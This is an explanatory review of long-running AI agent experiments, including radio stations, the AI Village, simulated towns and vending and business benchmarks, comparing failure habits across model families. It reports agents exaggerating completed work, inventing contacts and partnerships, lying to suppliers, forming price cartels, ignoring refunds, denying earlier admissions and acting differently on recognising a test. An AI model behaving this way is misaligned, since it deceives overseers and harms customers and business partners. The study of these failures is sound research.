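When Grok 4.3 took over in May, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained anything to say on air. Andon Labs found that these sounded more human than before. Yet listeners on the forum Hacker News heard the station introduce Miles Davis's "All Blues" repeatedly, and one reported that the loop was still going five hours later. lukaspetersson of Andon Labs blamed the model in *We let AIs run radio stations*, while another commenter suspected that the station's instructions had dropped out of the context window.

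The repetition continued after the version changed, so it could be a family trait, or Grok 4.3 could have copied it from a history full of repeated lines. The near-silence looks more like a trait of Grok 4.3 itself, which also stood out in *OmicsBench* for writing no answer and for made-up output. A radio station and a set of biology tasks have little in common, so the match is some evidence that the trait belongs to the version. The invented sponsors would match the made-up output, but The Decoder does not make clear which version invented them.

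GPT's station had no comparable breakdown. Its commentary read like short stories and often cited producers and release years. It mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average and 11 times at most, while every other station passed 100 on several days. Its vocabulary was also more varied, with the number of different words equal to 35% of the total word count. Tekofsky points out in *The AI Village in Numbers* that this ratio falls as a speaker says more, so a DJ who talks less tends to score higher. The difference in political mentions is harder to explain away. GPT had the same prompt and the same empty airtime as the other models, so its lack of a breakdown is good evidence that months of solitary broadcasting don't cause every model to break down.

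Steadiness did not bring GPT an audience. The stations opened to the public on 14 May, and Shimabukuro (2026), a secondhand account written with ChatGPT's help, gives results from a company update of 7 July:

| Station | Listening hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

Claude often acknowledged particular listeners, while GPT engaged with them less. The audience also exposed new weaknesses. After someone paid Grok one dollar, it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners coaxed Gemini into changing languages, and it once broadcast a Nazi marching song, then apologized. Grok's station later deteriorated so badly that Andon Labs paused it.

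One Hacker News reader wondered whether two separate Claudes would develop similar personalities. A second station for each model, with its own memory, would have been the most useful addition to the experiment. With only one station per model, anything that happened on air, including GPT's good behaviour, could be the result of an accident in a single run.

### The AI Village

The AI Village tests more versions from each maker, so it better shows which habits last from one version to the next. AI Digest, a research initiative, started the Village in April 2025 and had given 16 goals to 19 models by December, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The goals included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing poverty, and each took 20 to 80 hours. Every agent had its own computer, internet access and e-mail, and the agents shared a group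 chat. People could join the chat at first, but the organisers later closed it to them.

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the agents' memory works. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to a memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. For example, "the file seems to have uploaded" can become "the file is uploaded", and the agent starts its next session from that claim.

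During a contest to run the most profitable merchandise store, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the misses in its memory as software faults. Each entry made it more likely to interpret the next miss as another fault. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers had to step in with what they call an AI mental health intervention.

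The episode was brief. Tekofsky counted positive and negative words in 24 weeks of chat, and Gemini's negative words peaked around 15 July, at the end of the contest. Over the whole period, its share of negative words was barely higher than that of OpenAI's o3 and lower than that of Claude Opus 4.1. An account of the episode alone would make Gemini seem negative throughout, but an average over months would have hidden the episode.

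Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress, so the despair probably belonged to the older version or to its memory file. But Gemini 3 Pro may have kept a broader habit of explaining computer trouble by inventing something about its surroundings. The older version had imagined that it was trapped. During a chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to hallucinate that a human was operating its computer and was slowing down for lack of coffee. In 2026, AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* used the heading "From Tortured Artist to Fully-Fledged Conspiracy Theorist" for its comparison of Gemini 3.1 with its predecessor.

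The Gemini models in the two experiments also use similar vocabulary. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro* says that the agent tends to develop a "metaphysical vocabulary" around whatever it is doing. Its memory file from November 2026 gives its name as an "Operational Designation" and the date as a "Temporal Anchor". On the radio, Gemini 3 Flash had talked of "visceral anchors" and named a show "The Operational Manifest". Because these are different versions doing different work in different harnesses, inflated pseudo-technical language is the best candidate for a family trait in either experiment. The evidence is still only a handful of phrases, and someone would have to count such language in other models' memory files to show that Gemini uses more of it.

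**GPT.** OpenAI's o3 was responsible for the confabulation that wasted the most time in the Village. While the agents were organizing an event, it claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Every other agent accepted the claim, and the group lost more than eight hours. o3 also invented a phone and a budget. When it couldn't find real data, it habitually wrote plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. The Village's organizers eventually removed it.

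Both o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. GPT-5.2 has not done this, nor has it invented resources as o3 did. Other OpenAI models wasted time in other ways. GPT-4o kept falling asleep, and GPT-4.1 kept looping. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.4 had neither problem by 2026 but spent time on a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor it.

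Tekofsky concludes that OpenAI's agents are prone to disregarding goals. That's true of several of them, but the description covers sleeping, looping, spreadsheets and needless searches, so it is too broad to predict what the next version will do. The specific habits seem to belong to individual versions. OpenAI's models also differed from one another in the comparison of 25 models' strategic reasoning, which makes a shared profile less likely.

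Claude agents led on nearly every goal, but they repeatedly exaggerated. Claude Opus 4 made a profit of $126 in the merchandise contest, against about $40 for its competitors. It also claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. While promoting a benefits screener and a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails, most of them to addresses that didn't exist. Most of the e-mails contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities.

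Kozobarich traces how one such claim grew. The charity Heifer International answered a pitch for the benefits screener with a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The claim began as drift from a real reply, though someone who saw only the last e-mail would call it confabulation.

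Exaggeration appeared in more than one Claude agent, so it may be a family trait. It isn't unique to Claude, though, as AI Digest's profile of Gemini 3.1 Pro says that it also overstates what it has completed. Claude agents may also have had more opportunities to exaggerate. An agent that spends its week on a spreadsheet, for example, sends few e-mails to charities in which it could make false claims. A fair comparison would need the number of false claims per message or per completed task, which the Village's totals do not provide.

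Other Claude behaviour clearly depended on circumstances. Opus 4 adopted the persona of a fantasy villain for a while because a human visitor to the chat suggested it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling with short and technically broken sessions, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early, even though giving up was supposed to be typical of Gemini.

### Drift that spreads through a group

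The agents in the Village read one another's messages all day, so an agent's input includes other models' mistakes as well as its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports of broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. In cases like this, a failure that starts with one model appears in several models' trajectories.

A group can also drift without any agent making an obvious mistake. Opus 4 proposed a work of art that a satellite could see, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled it down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's additions until the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones, while o3 drew up flowcharts for the data. This took five minutes. Kozobarich points out that each addition made some sense given the previous one. Models from three makers contributed, so there is little point in attributing the failure to one family.

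By 2026, the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. In one game that year, the agents secretly rolled dice to decide who would be a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was one, then denied having said so, even after Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had noticed it first, apologized for spreading unverified information. A confident denial was enough to make agents drift from a true belief to a false one.

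Human observers can get the facts wrong too. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and then took the organisers' correction as gaslighting. In what appears to be the same incident, the document did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name the file, so neither the agents nor the organisers could find it. Hallucination was a sensible guess given o3's record, but observers who expect a model to invent things are more likely to count an ambiguous case against it.

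Tekofsky warns against reading too much into these differences. Each model had one persistent instance with one memory, so we can't distinguish a model's own tendencies from the effects of what it happened to record there. Tekofsky asks, for example, whether a fresh Gemini would have become convinced that its software was broken. The organisers also gave a few of the goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. Repeating these solo runs with an empty memory each time would be a good way to test the family traits that the organisers propose.

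Comparing only a few models also makes it easy to see patterns that are due to chance. In Tekofsky's analysis of chat style, OpenAI models ranked first for cheerfulness, vocabulary and formality. But six of the 12 models were OpenAI's, so if every model were equally likely to win each measure, OpenAI models would win all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A different OpenAI model won each measure, which suggests three separate quirks rather than a style shared by OpenAI's models. The chance of finding some pattern is higher if the researcher chooses the measures after looking at the data.

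### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a startup that sells AI to companies, dealt with part of this problem by running five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of models. The roles and starting conditions were the same in every town. Agents had more than 120 tools, which they could use to move around, talk, vote on laws and commit crimes such as arson. They died if they didn't take certain actions to obtain energy.

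The towns ended up very different:

| Town | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived, held hundreds of votes and added 32 articles to their constitution |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | The agents passed only two laws |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The agents passed laws and ignored them, and all were dead within four days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died and three survived |
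| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

The crime totals come from alphai.cz (2026), and Fortune (2026) also gives the totals for Claude and Grok. The details of Claude's votes and constitution come from *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026), a podcast about the experiment. The details of the laws and the mixed town's survivors come from heise's *Research simulation*.

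These figures describe one run of each town. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports that the company ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but each town's overall behaviour stayed the same. If so, the differences between the towns are much less likely to be accidents of a single run than those between the radio stations. But if, for example, Gemini's town had 683 crimes in one run and 150 in another, its ranking against Grok's town could change, even though it would still count as lawless.

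The totals also exaggerate the difference between Gemini and Grok. Both towns averaged 46 crimes a day, Gemini's over 15 days and Grok's over four, so Gemini's total is higher because its town lasted longer. Grok's town had little crime for two days and a sharp rise on the third, and it was extinct by the fourth. The main difference is whether the towns survived their crime, which a count of crimes doesn't measure.

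Even the difference between zero and several hundred crimes may reflect a much smaller difference between the models. Agents react to one another, so one theft can provoke another. If each crime provokes r further crimes on average, and r is below 1, one initial crime leads to a total of 1/(1−r) crimes, which is two when r is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If r is above 1, crime keeps growing until something stops it. Two models with slightly different tendencies to retaliate could therefore produce very different amounts of crime. This calculation is an illustration, and Emergence AI did not measure r, but Grok's sudden rise would fit a value above 1.

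Because they influence one another, ten copies of a model in one town are also closer to one observation than to ten.

Agents that commit few crimes can still fail in other ways. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes and passed two laws, but heise's report implies that they neglected to eat. Doing too little is a failure in a town where agents need energy to live. This somewhat resembles GPT's behavior on the radio, where it avoided trouble but engaged less with listeners. Both could come from a general tendency in GPT models to do less when the goal is vague, though GPT-5, which spent weeks on spreadsheets, doesn't fit that description very well.

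The 32 articles that Claude's agents added to their constitution in 15 days might reflect good government, or they might be busywork like the Village's scavenger hunt. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which AI agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. The survival of all ten of Claude's agents is better evidence that their town worked.

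The experiment is weakest at separating the effects of model family from those of model version. It includes only one version from each maker, and three of these are small or fast models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from Anthropic's middle tier. Claude's success could therefore come from its greater ability to plan, its character or both. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been an interesting check, given what it did with a radio station.

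Gemini 3 Flash took part in both experiments, so the same version can be compared on two tasks. It produced rigid, repetitive jargon on the radio and had the highest crime total in the simulated town. The same tendency to persist with a pattern may explain both results, but an explanation like that is easy to construct afterwards. At least on the surface, knowing how the model failed on the radio would not have helped predict how it would fail in the town.

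### The mixed town

The mixed town offers a way to check whether models keep their habits among other models. Its 352 crimes don't by themselves show that Claude and GPT agents behaved worse there, even though those models' own towns had only two crimes between them. Gemini and Grok agents could have committed about that many on their own. In their own towns, they committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. If the mixed town had two or three agents of each kind, and the Gemini and Grok agents kept up that rate for 15 days, they would have committed between about 270 and 410 crimes.

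Crime in the mixed town, however, rose steeply and then stopped when seven agents died. The agents must have committed their 352 crimes in less than 15 days, which suggests that some of them behaved worse than their models did in single-model towns. The Gemini and Grok agents may have committed more crimes because their victims were less likely to retaliate, or the Claude and GPT agents may have started retaliating. Separating these explanations would require each agent's crime count and the number of days it was alive, not just a town-wide total.

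The deaths are more informative than the crimes. Ten Claude agents all survived in a town of their own, but including some Claude agents did not make the mixed town safe. An agent's fate evidently depends heavily on its neighbours, so a model's record among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will do among other models. The result is weaker evidence about mixed teams doing ordinary work, where the agents share a goal and don't have to compete for energy to stay alive.

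## How do models fail when they run a simulated business for a year?

A simulated shop is closer to ordinary work than a town where agents compete for energy, and researchers can restart it as often as they can afford to. Any recent model can easily e-mail a supplier, set a price or move stock from a storeroom to a machine. The task is hard because consequences arrive late. An agent that forgets to reorder in March has empty shelves in April, and an agent that signs up a bad client may find out weeks later, when the warning signs have dropped out of its context window. To do well, an agent has to keep an accurate picture of the business and act on it for months. Researchers call this long-term coherence, and they usually measure it by the money left at the end.

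### Vending-Bench in 2025

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agents had to find wholesalers, order by e-mail, stock the machine and set prices. They saw only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, but they could save notes and look them up. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

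Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and one person who played for five hours reached $844. But at least one of Claude's runs sold nothing, and every model had runs that derailed.

Claude's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began with a false belief and turned into narrative drift. The agent believed that an order had arrived before it had, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also wrongly thought that ten days without sales would end the game. It appealed to a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

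o3-mini failed less dramatically. For long periods it only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o sent the fewest e-mails of the four main models, which left them with little to sell. The models seem to fail in different ways, but the evidence comes from a handful of runs of models that are now very old.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when runs derailed and when the context window filled up, which would have suggested that the models failed because they forgot things. That makes sense for a run like Claude's, because an agent that has just announced that it is closing its business still has the announcement in its recent history, and a larger memory wouldn't remove it.

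### Vending-Bench 2 in late 2026

The current version lasts a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, swap goods or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The prompt tells agents that only their final bank balance counts. These averages, each from five or six runs, come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

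| Family | Average final balance by version, lowest first |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Sol $14,428; GPT-6 Astra $15,515 |
| Claude | Fable 5.1 $5,422; Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 5.5 $9,235; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |
| GLM | GLM-5.3 $8,164; GLM-5.2 $8,314 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model earns about a quarter of that.

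The strongest models no longer get worse as the year goes on. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Weaker results now come more from poor buying than from the collapses that were common in 2025.

Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench's everyday tasks, but in November it ranked only 12th in the year-long vending simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the agent correctly identified the simulation as a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and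 sudden closures, but it's less clear that they caused the small orders.

Earlier Fable versions also did poorly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. Fable 5.1 made about half as much as Opus 5. Apparently, a weakness can persist across one line of models in a family and be milder or absent in another. Fable 5 had also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, so awareness of the test may be part of the pattern.

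Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money. The same version was almost silent on Andon's radio station. Doing too little would explain both results, but a low balance alone doesn't show how an agent failed. Whatever caused the loss was gone by Grok 4.7.

### Deals, lies and refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a round in July 2026. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which ones. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi.

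In one well-known episode, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight, and that Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified (Сизов, 2026).

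Opus broke the most truces overall, even though Sol looks like the traitor in this story. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus also paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. The truce counts would be more useful as rates, because an agent that makes more deals has more chances to break one.

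Because the prompt asks only for profit, some of this conduct is a failure by an owner's standards but not by the benchmark's. It still fits the four styles, since a made-up quote is deliberate confabulation and leaving a refund request unanswered is an omission.

To separate lies from errors, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the agent's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Models often misremember prices, so a looser count would mix two different failures. Some cases are clearly lies. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda, asked for $1.00 and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the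 price.

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, object that Vending-Bench's suppliers are language models and can reward unrealistic promises. The simulation may therefore make lying more profitable than it would be in a real business, where a human wholesaler might ask to see the invoice.

Andon Labs has repeated these tests across many versions, which allows a rough comparison within families. The entry for Opus 4.6 comes from Claude World, which summarizes Andon's report of February 2026:

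| Version | Price deals with rivals | False claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organized a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined deals, never started one | Mostly stopped |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started deals | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Started or joined deals in all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None, though it considered them about 30 times | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | None | None found |
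| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor and undercut it | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Yes |

Price-fixing seems to be a trait of particular versions, since it appears or disappears with almost every Claude release. Lying to suppliers is a better candidate for a Claude family trait. Most Claude versions do it, and until September 2026 no GPT model that Andon Labs had tested did. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 now do it too, so it distinguishes Claude from its rivals less well than before.

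Even the differences between versions come from few runs. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents in the Arena, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that it still colluded more than twice as often per message as Opus 4.8.

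GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model and never lied, so a model doesn't have to be dishonest to score well. Better conduct did come with lower profits in one case, Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs (2026) described as better behaved than earlier Claude models and much worse at the task.

### From noticing to acting

Vending-Bench gives quick feedback on some mistakes, since a bad price reduces sales the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench* to give slower and less obvious feedback. Its agents run a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. They choose contracts from a marketplace, assign staff and pay wages that rise with every completed contract.

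About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once an agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount. The agent then almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the promised reward. These clients offer good money and aren't labeled, so an agent can identify them only from its own record of failures. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, and it can keep older information only by writing it on a scratchpad, a page of notes that the harness adds to every prompt.

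He et al. ran each of 12 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models finished with less money than they started with. About 15 of the 36 simulated companies went bankrupt, and adversarial clients accounted for 47% of those bankruptcies, or roughly seven. Half of the models accepted adversarial contracts more often than if they had chosen at random.

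The researchers describe coherence as a chain in which an agent must perceive a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it consistently. They examined four models that broke the chain in different places:

| | Average final funds | Bankrupt | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Hardly recorded any lessons |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Recorded problems without acting on them |
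| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Wrote correct rules, then dropped them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Mostly succeeded |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run. Every turn, it accepted a contract, assigned all eight employees, started the work and moved time forward. It accepted 12 adversarial contracts and failed all of them. It still made a profit because it completed enough non-adversarial contracts to cover the losses.

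Grok 4.20 diagnosed its problems well. It noted that it had one month of money left and named a client to avoid. Then, with six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. It also left another contract unfinished, without cancelling it, for the 81 days before Grok went bankrupt. This is an unusual form of refusal to update, because the agent's stated beliefs were correct but its actions didn't change. He and colleagues say Grok issued the fewest commands per turn of any model, 0.92, but their table gives lower figures for three others, including Gemini 3 Flash at 0.24. Low activity therefore doesn't explain Grok's losses.

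Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. It ran an average of seven contracts at once, and as many as 16. Of its 17 failed contracts, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Its outdated notes still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

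The prompt may partly explain this. It told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicted Sonnet's own rule, and both were in its context on every turn. Taking on too much work therefore broke Sonnet's rule but followed the prompt. Opus 4.6 had the same prompt and averaged two contracts at once, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. It usually flagged the adversarial clients by about turn 25, and it inspected contracts before accepting them. But in its weakest run, it accepted a contract in August from a client it had blacklisted.

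YC-Bench can't test whether an agent looks up its own notes, because the harness shows them to the agent every turn. The original Vending-Bench could test this, and there Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money even though it never looked up the long daily summaries it wrote. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped it reason.

He and colleagues say that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and most of the others wrote fewer than one. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns but usually went bankrupt, so taking notes is not enough to succeed. Note-taking may also be more a sign of a capable model than a cause of its success, and nobody tested this by removing the scratchpad.

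When agents could see their last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 27%, but GPT-5.4 did worse. All four models tested did worse when they could see still more turns. This agrees with Vending-Bench's earlier finding that a full context window is not the main problem.

### Running a software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, a harder test, an agent runs a fictional software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can query a database of 19 tables, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay. Costs are immediate, while the effects of research or poor service may take weeks to show. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history, keeping only its instructions and a memory file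 that the agent maintains.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three ever finished with more than they started with:

| | Best final cash | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |

The first column lists only each model's best run, so it shows what a model can do, not what an owner should expect. Sol's other two companies failed around day 190. Every run used the same random seed, which fixed many of the market's hidden features, so the agent's own choices probably caused much of the gap between $11 million and bankruptcy.

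A simple program with no language model made $15.76 million, more than any agent. It kept its prices and usage limits fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use. The program had an advantage because the researchers tried many settings on the simulator and kept the best, while the models had to discover how the market worked as they went. Still, the result shows that a steady, fairly simple policy could have made a lot of money, and that the agents either didn't find one or didn't stick to it.

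The two Claude models reached their best results in different ways. Opus 4.8 explored widely, built a large customer base early and became passive once it had cash reserves. By the middle of the simulation it had no customers left. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base until the final week and was still revising its plans near the end. It spent 88% of its product development money on particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8.

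In this respect, Opus 4.8 resembled a rival company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more than it resembled the older Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol also grew quickly and then depleted its customer base, which reached zero by day 420. Opus 4.7, like Opus 4.8, turned to waiting and protecting cash, but much earlier. These descriptions cover only each model's most profitable run, and the failed runs may have looked quite different.

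The harness also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues moved Fable 5 to Claude Code and Sol to Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that prompts written for software engineering caused this.

### Do versions of one family fail alike?

YC-Bench allows a more direct check, because it tested several models from each of three makers under the same conditions:

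| | Notes per 100 turns | Inspections per accepted contract | Contracts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.0 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

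The GPT models have little in common. GPT-5.4 took more notes than any other model in the study, while its two smaller versions took almost none. The smaller versions behaved much more like Gemini models than like GPT-5.4.

The three Gemini models resemble one another, and size can't explain this because Gemini 3.1 Pro is the largest of them. But Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, like the Gemini models, wrote fewer than one note per 100 turns and almost never inspected a contract, so these habits may be what most models do by default.

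Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both wrote notes often, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the first Vending-Bench. Frequent note-taking is plausibly a family habit, but it isn't a failure. The models' failures differed, as Sonnet 4.6 dropped its rules, Opus 4.6 mostly kept them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its own.

The same version can also do much better in one simulated business than in another. Gemini 3 Flash survived all three runs of YC-Bench but went bankrupt in all three runs of CEO-Bench. Fable 5 had the best run of any model in CEO-Bench but was mediocre at running a vending machine. These results are too mixed to call either version good or bad at business in general, let alone its whole family.

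Some of these differences could be luck. If a model survives all three of its runs, its true risk of bankruptcy could still be as high as 63%, because a model with that risk survives three runs 5% of the time. Comparing two models is even harder. The largest gap that three runs each can produce is one model going bankrupt every time and the other never, but if three bankruptcies fell at random among the six runs, they would split that way 10% of the time. With five runs each, the equivalent split would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so five runs can establish an extreme difference between two models, but not a moderate one.

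Average balances have the same problem. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's score as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094. That range overlaps with those of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which come from four makers. GPT-6 Astra's lead is clearer because its range doesn't overlap with any of theirs.

More runs of the same versions would make such comparisons more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether families differ. Answering that question depends more on the number of versions tested. CEO-Bench included six Claude versions, more than from any other maker. Each went bankrupt in one or two of its three runs, while the other ten models ranged from no bankruptcies to three. This hints at a resemblance among Anthropic's models, which also clustered tightly in the comparison of strategic reasoning. However, the six versions' best results ranged from $38,000 to $12.6 million.

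Results from the radio stations and the simulated towns suggested that GPT models do too little when the goal is vague. The simulated businesses only partly support this. In YC-Bench, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano issued fewer than one command per ten turns, but GPT-5.4 issued 2.6 per turn, more than any other model.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes another case, a test with real money. Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, after spending $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing. It did little, as the theory predicts, but that may have been the best strategy over 77 hours. In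 the year-long vending simulation, where an idle agent would run out of money, GPT models make the most profit.

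## Which models invent facts or report success they did not achieve?

When GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing, the accounts made that obvious. On most long tasks, though, the owner has little evidence of the outcome except the agent's own report, which can mislead in three ways.

The agent may invent a source or a figure, such as an invoice number for the bakery's missing flour bill. It may claim an action it never took, such as checking the books against the bank statement. Or it may overstate a real but weak result, for example by calling a new loaf a success because it sold well on one Saturday. The first two are confabulation. The third may contain no false sentences, so it is closer to selective omission. A model can be prone to one and not the others, so it matters which one a test measures.

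### How a false report comes about

Agents often invent a figure because a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) asked models for exact values that only a tool could supply, then made the tool return something unusable. The false answers included invented values, corrupted content that the model repeated, and missing data that it read as zero.

On a long task, the agent may then save the false figure to a file. If the bakery's till sends no data for Tuesday and the agent enters £0, nothing in the ledger distinguishes that entry from a day with no sales when the agent adds up the month. o3's placeholders in the AI Village came to be treated as facts in much the same way.

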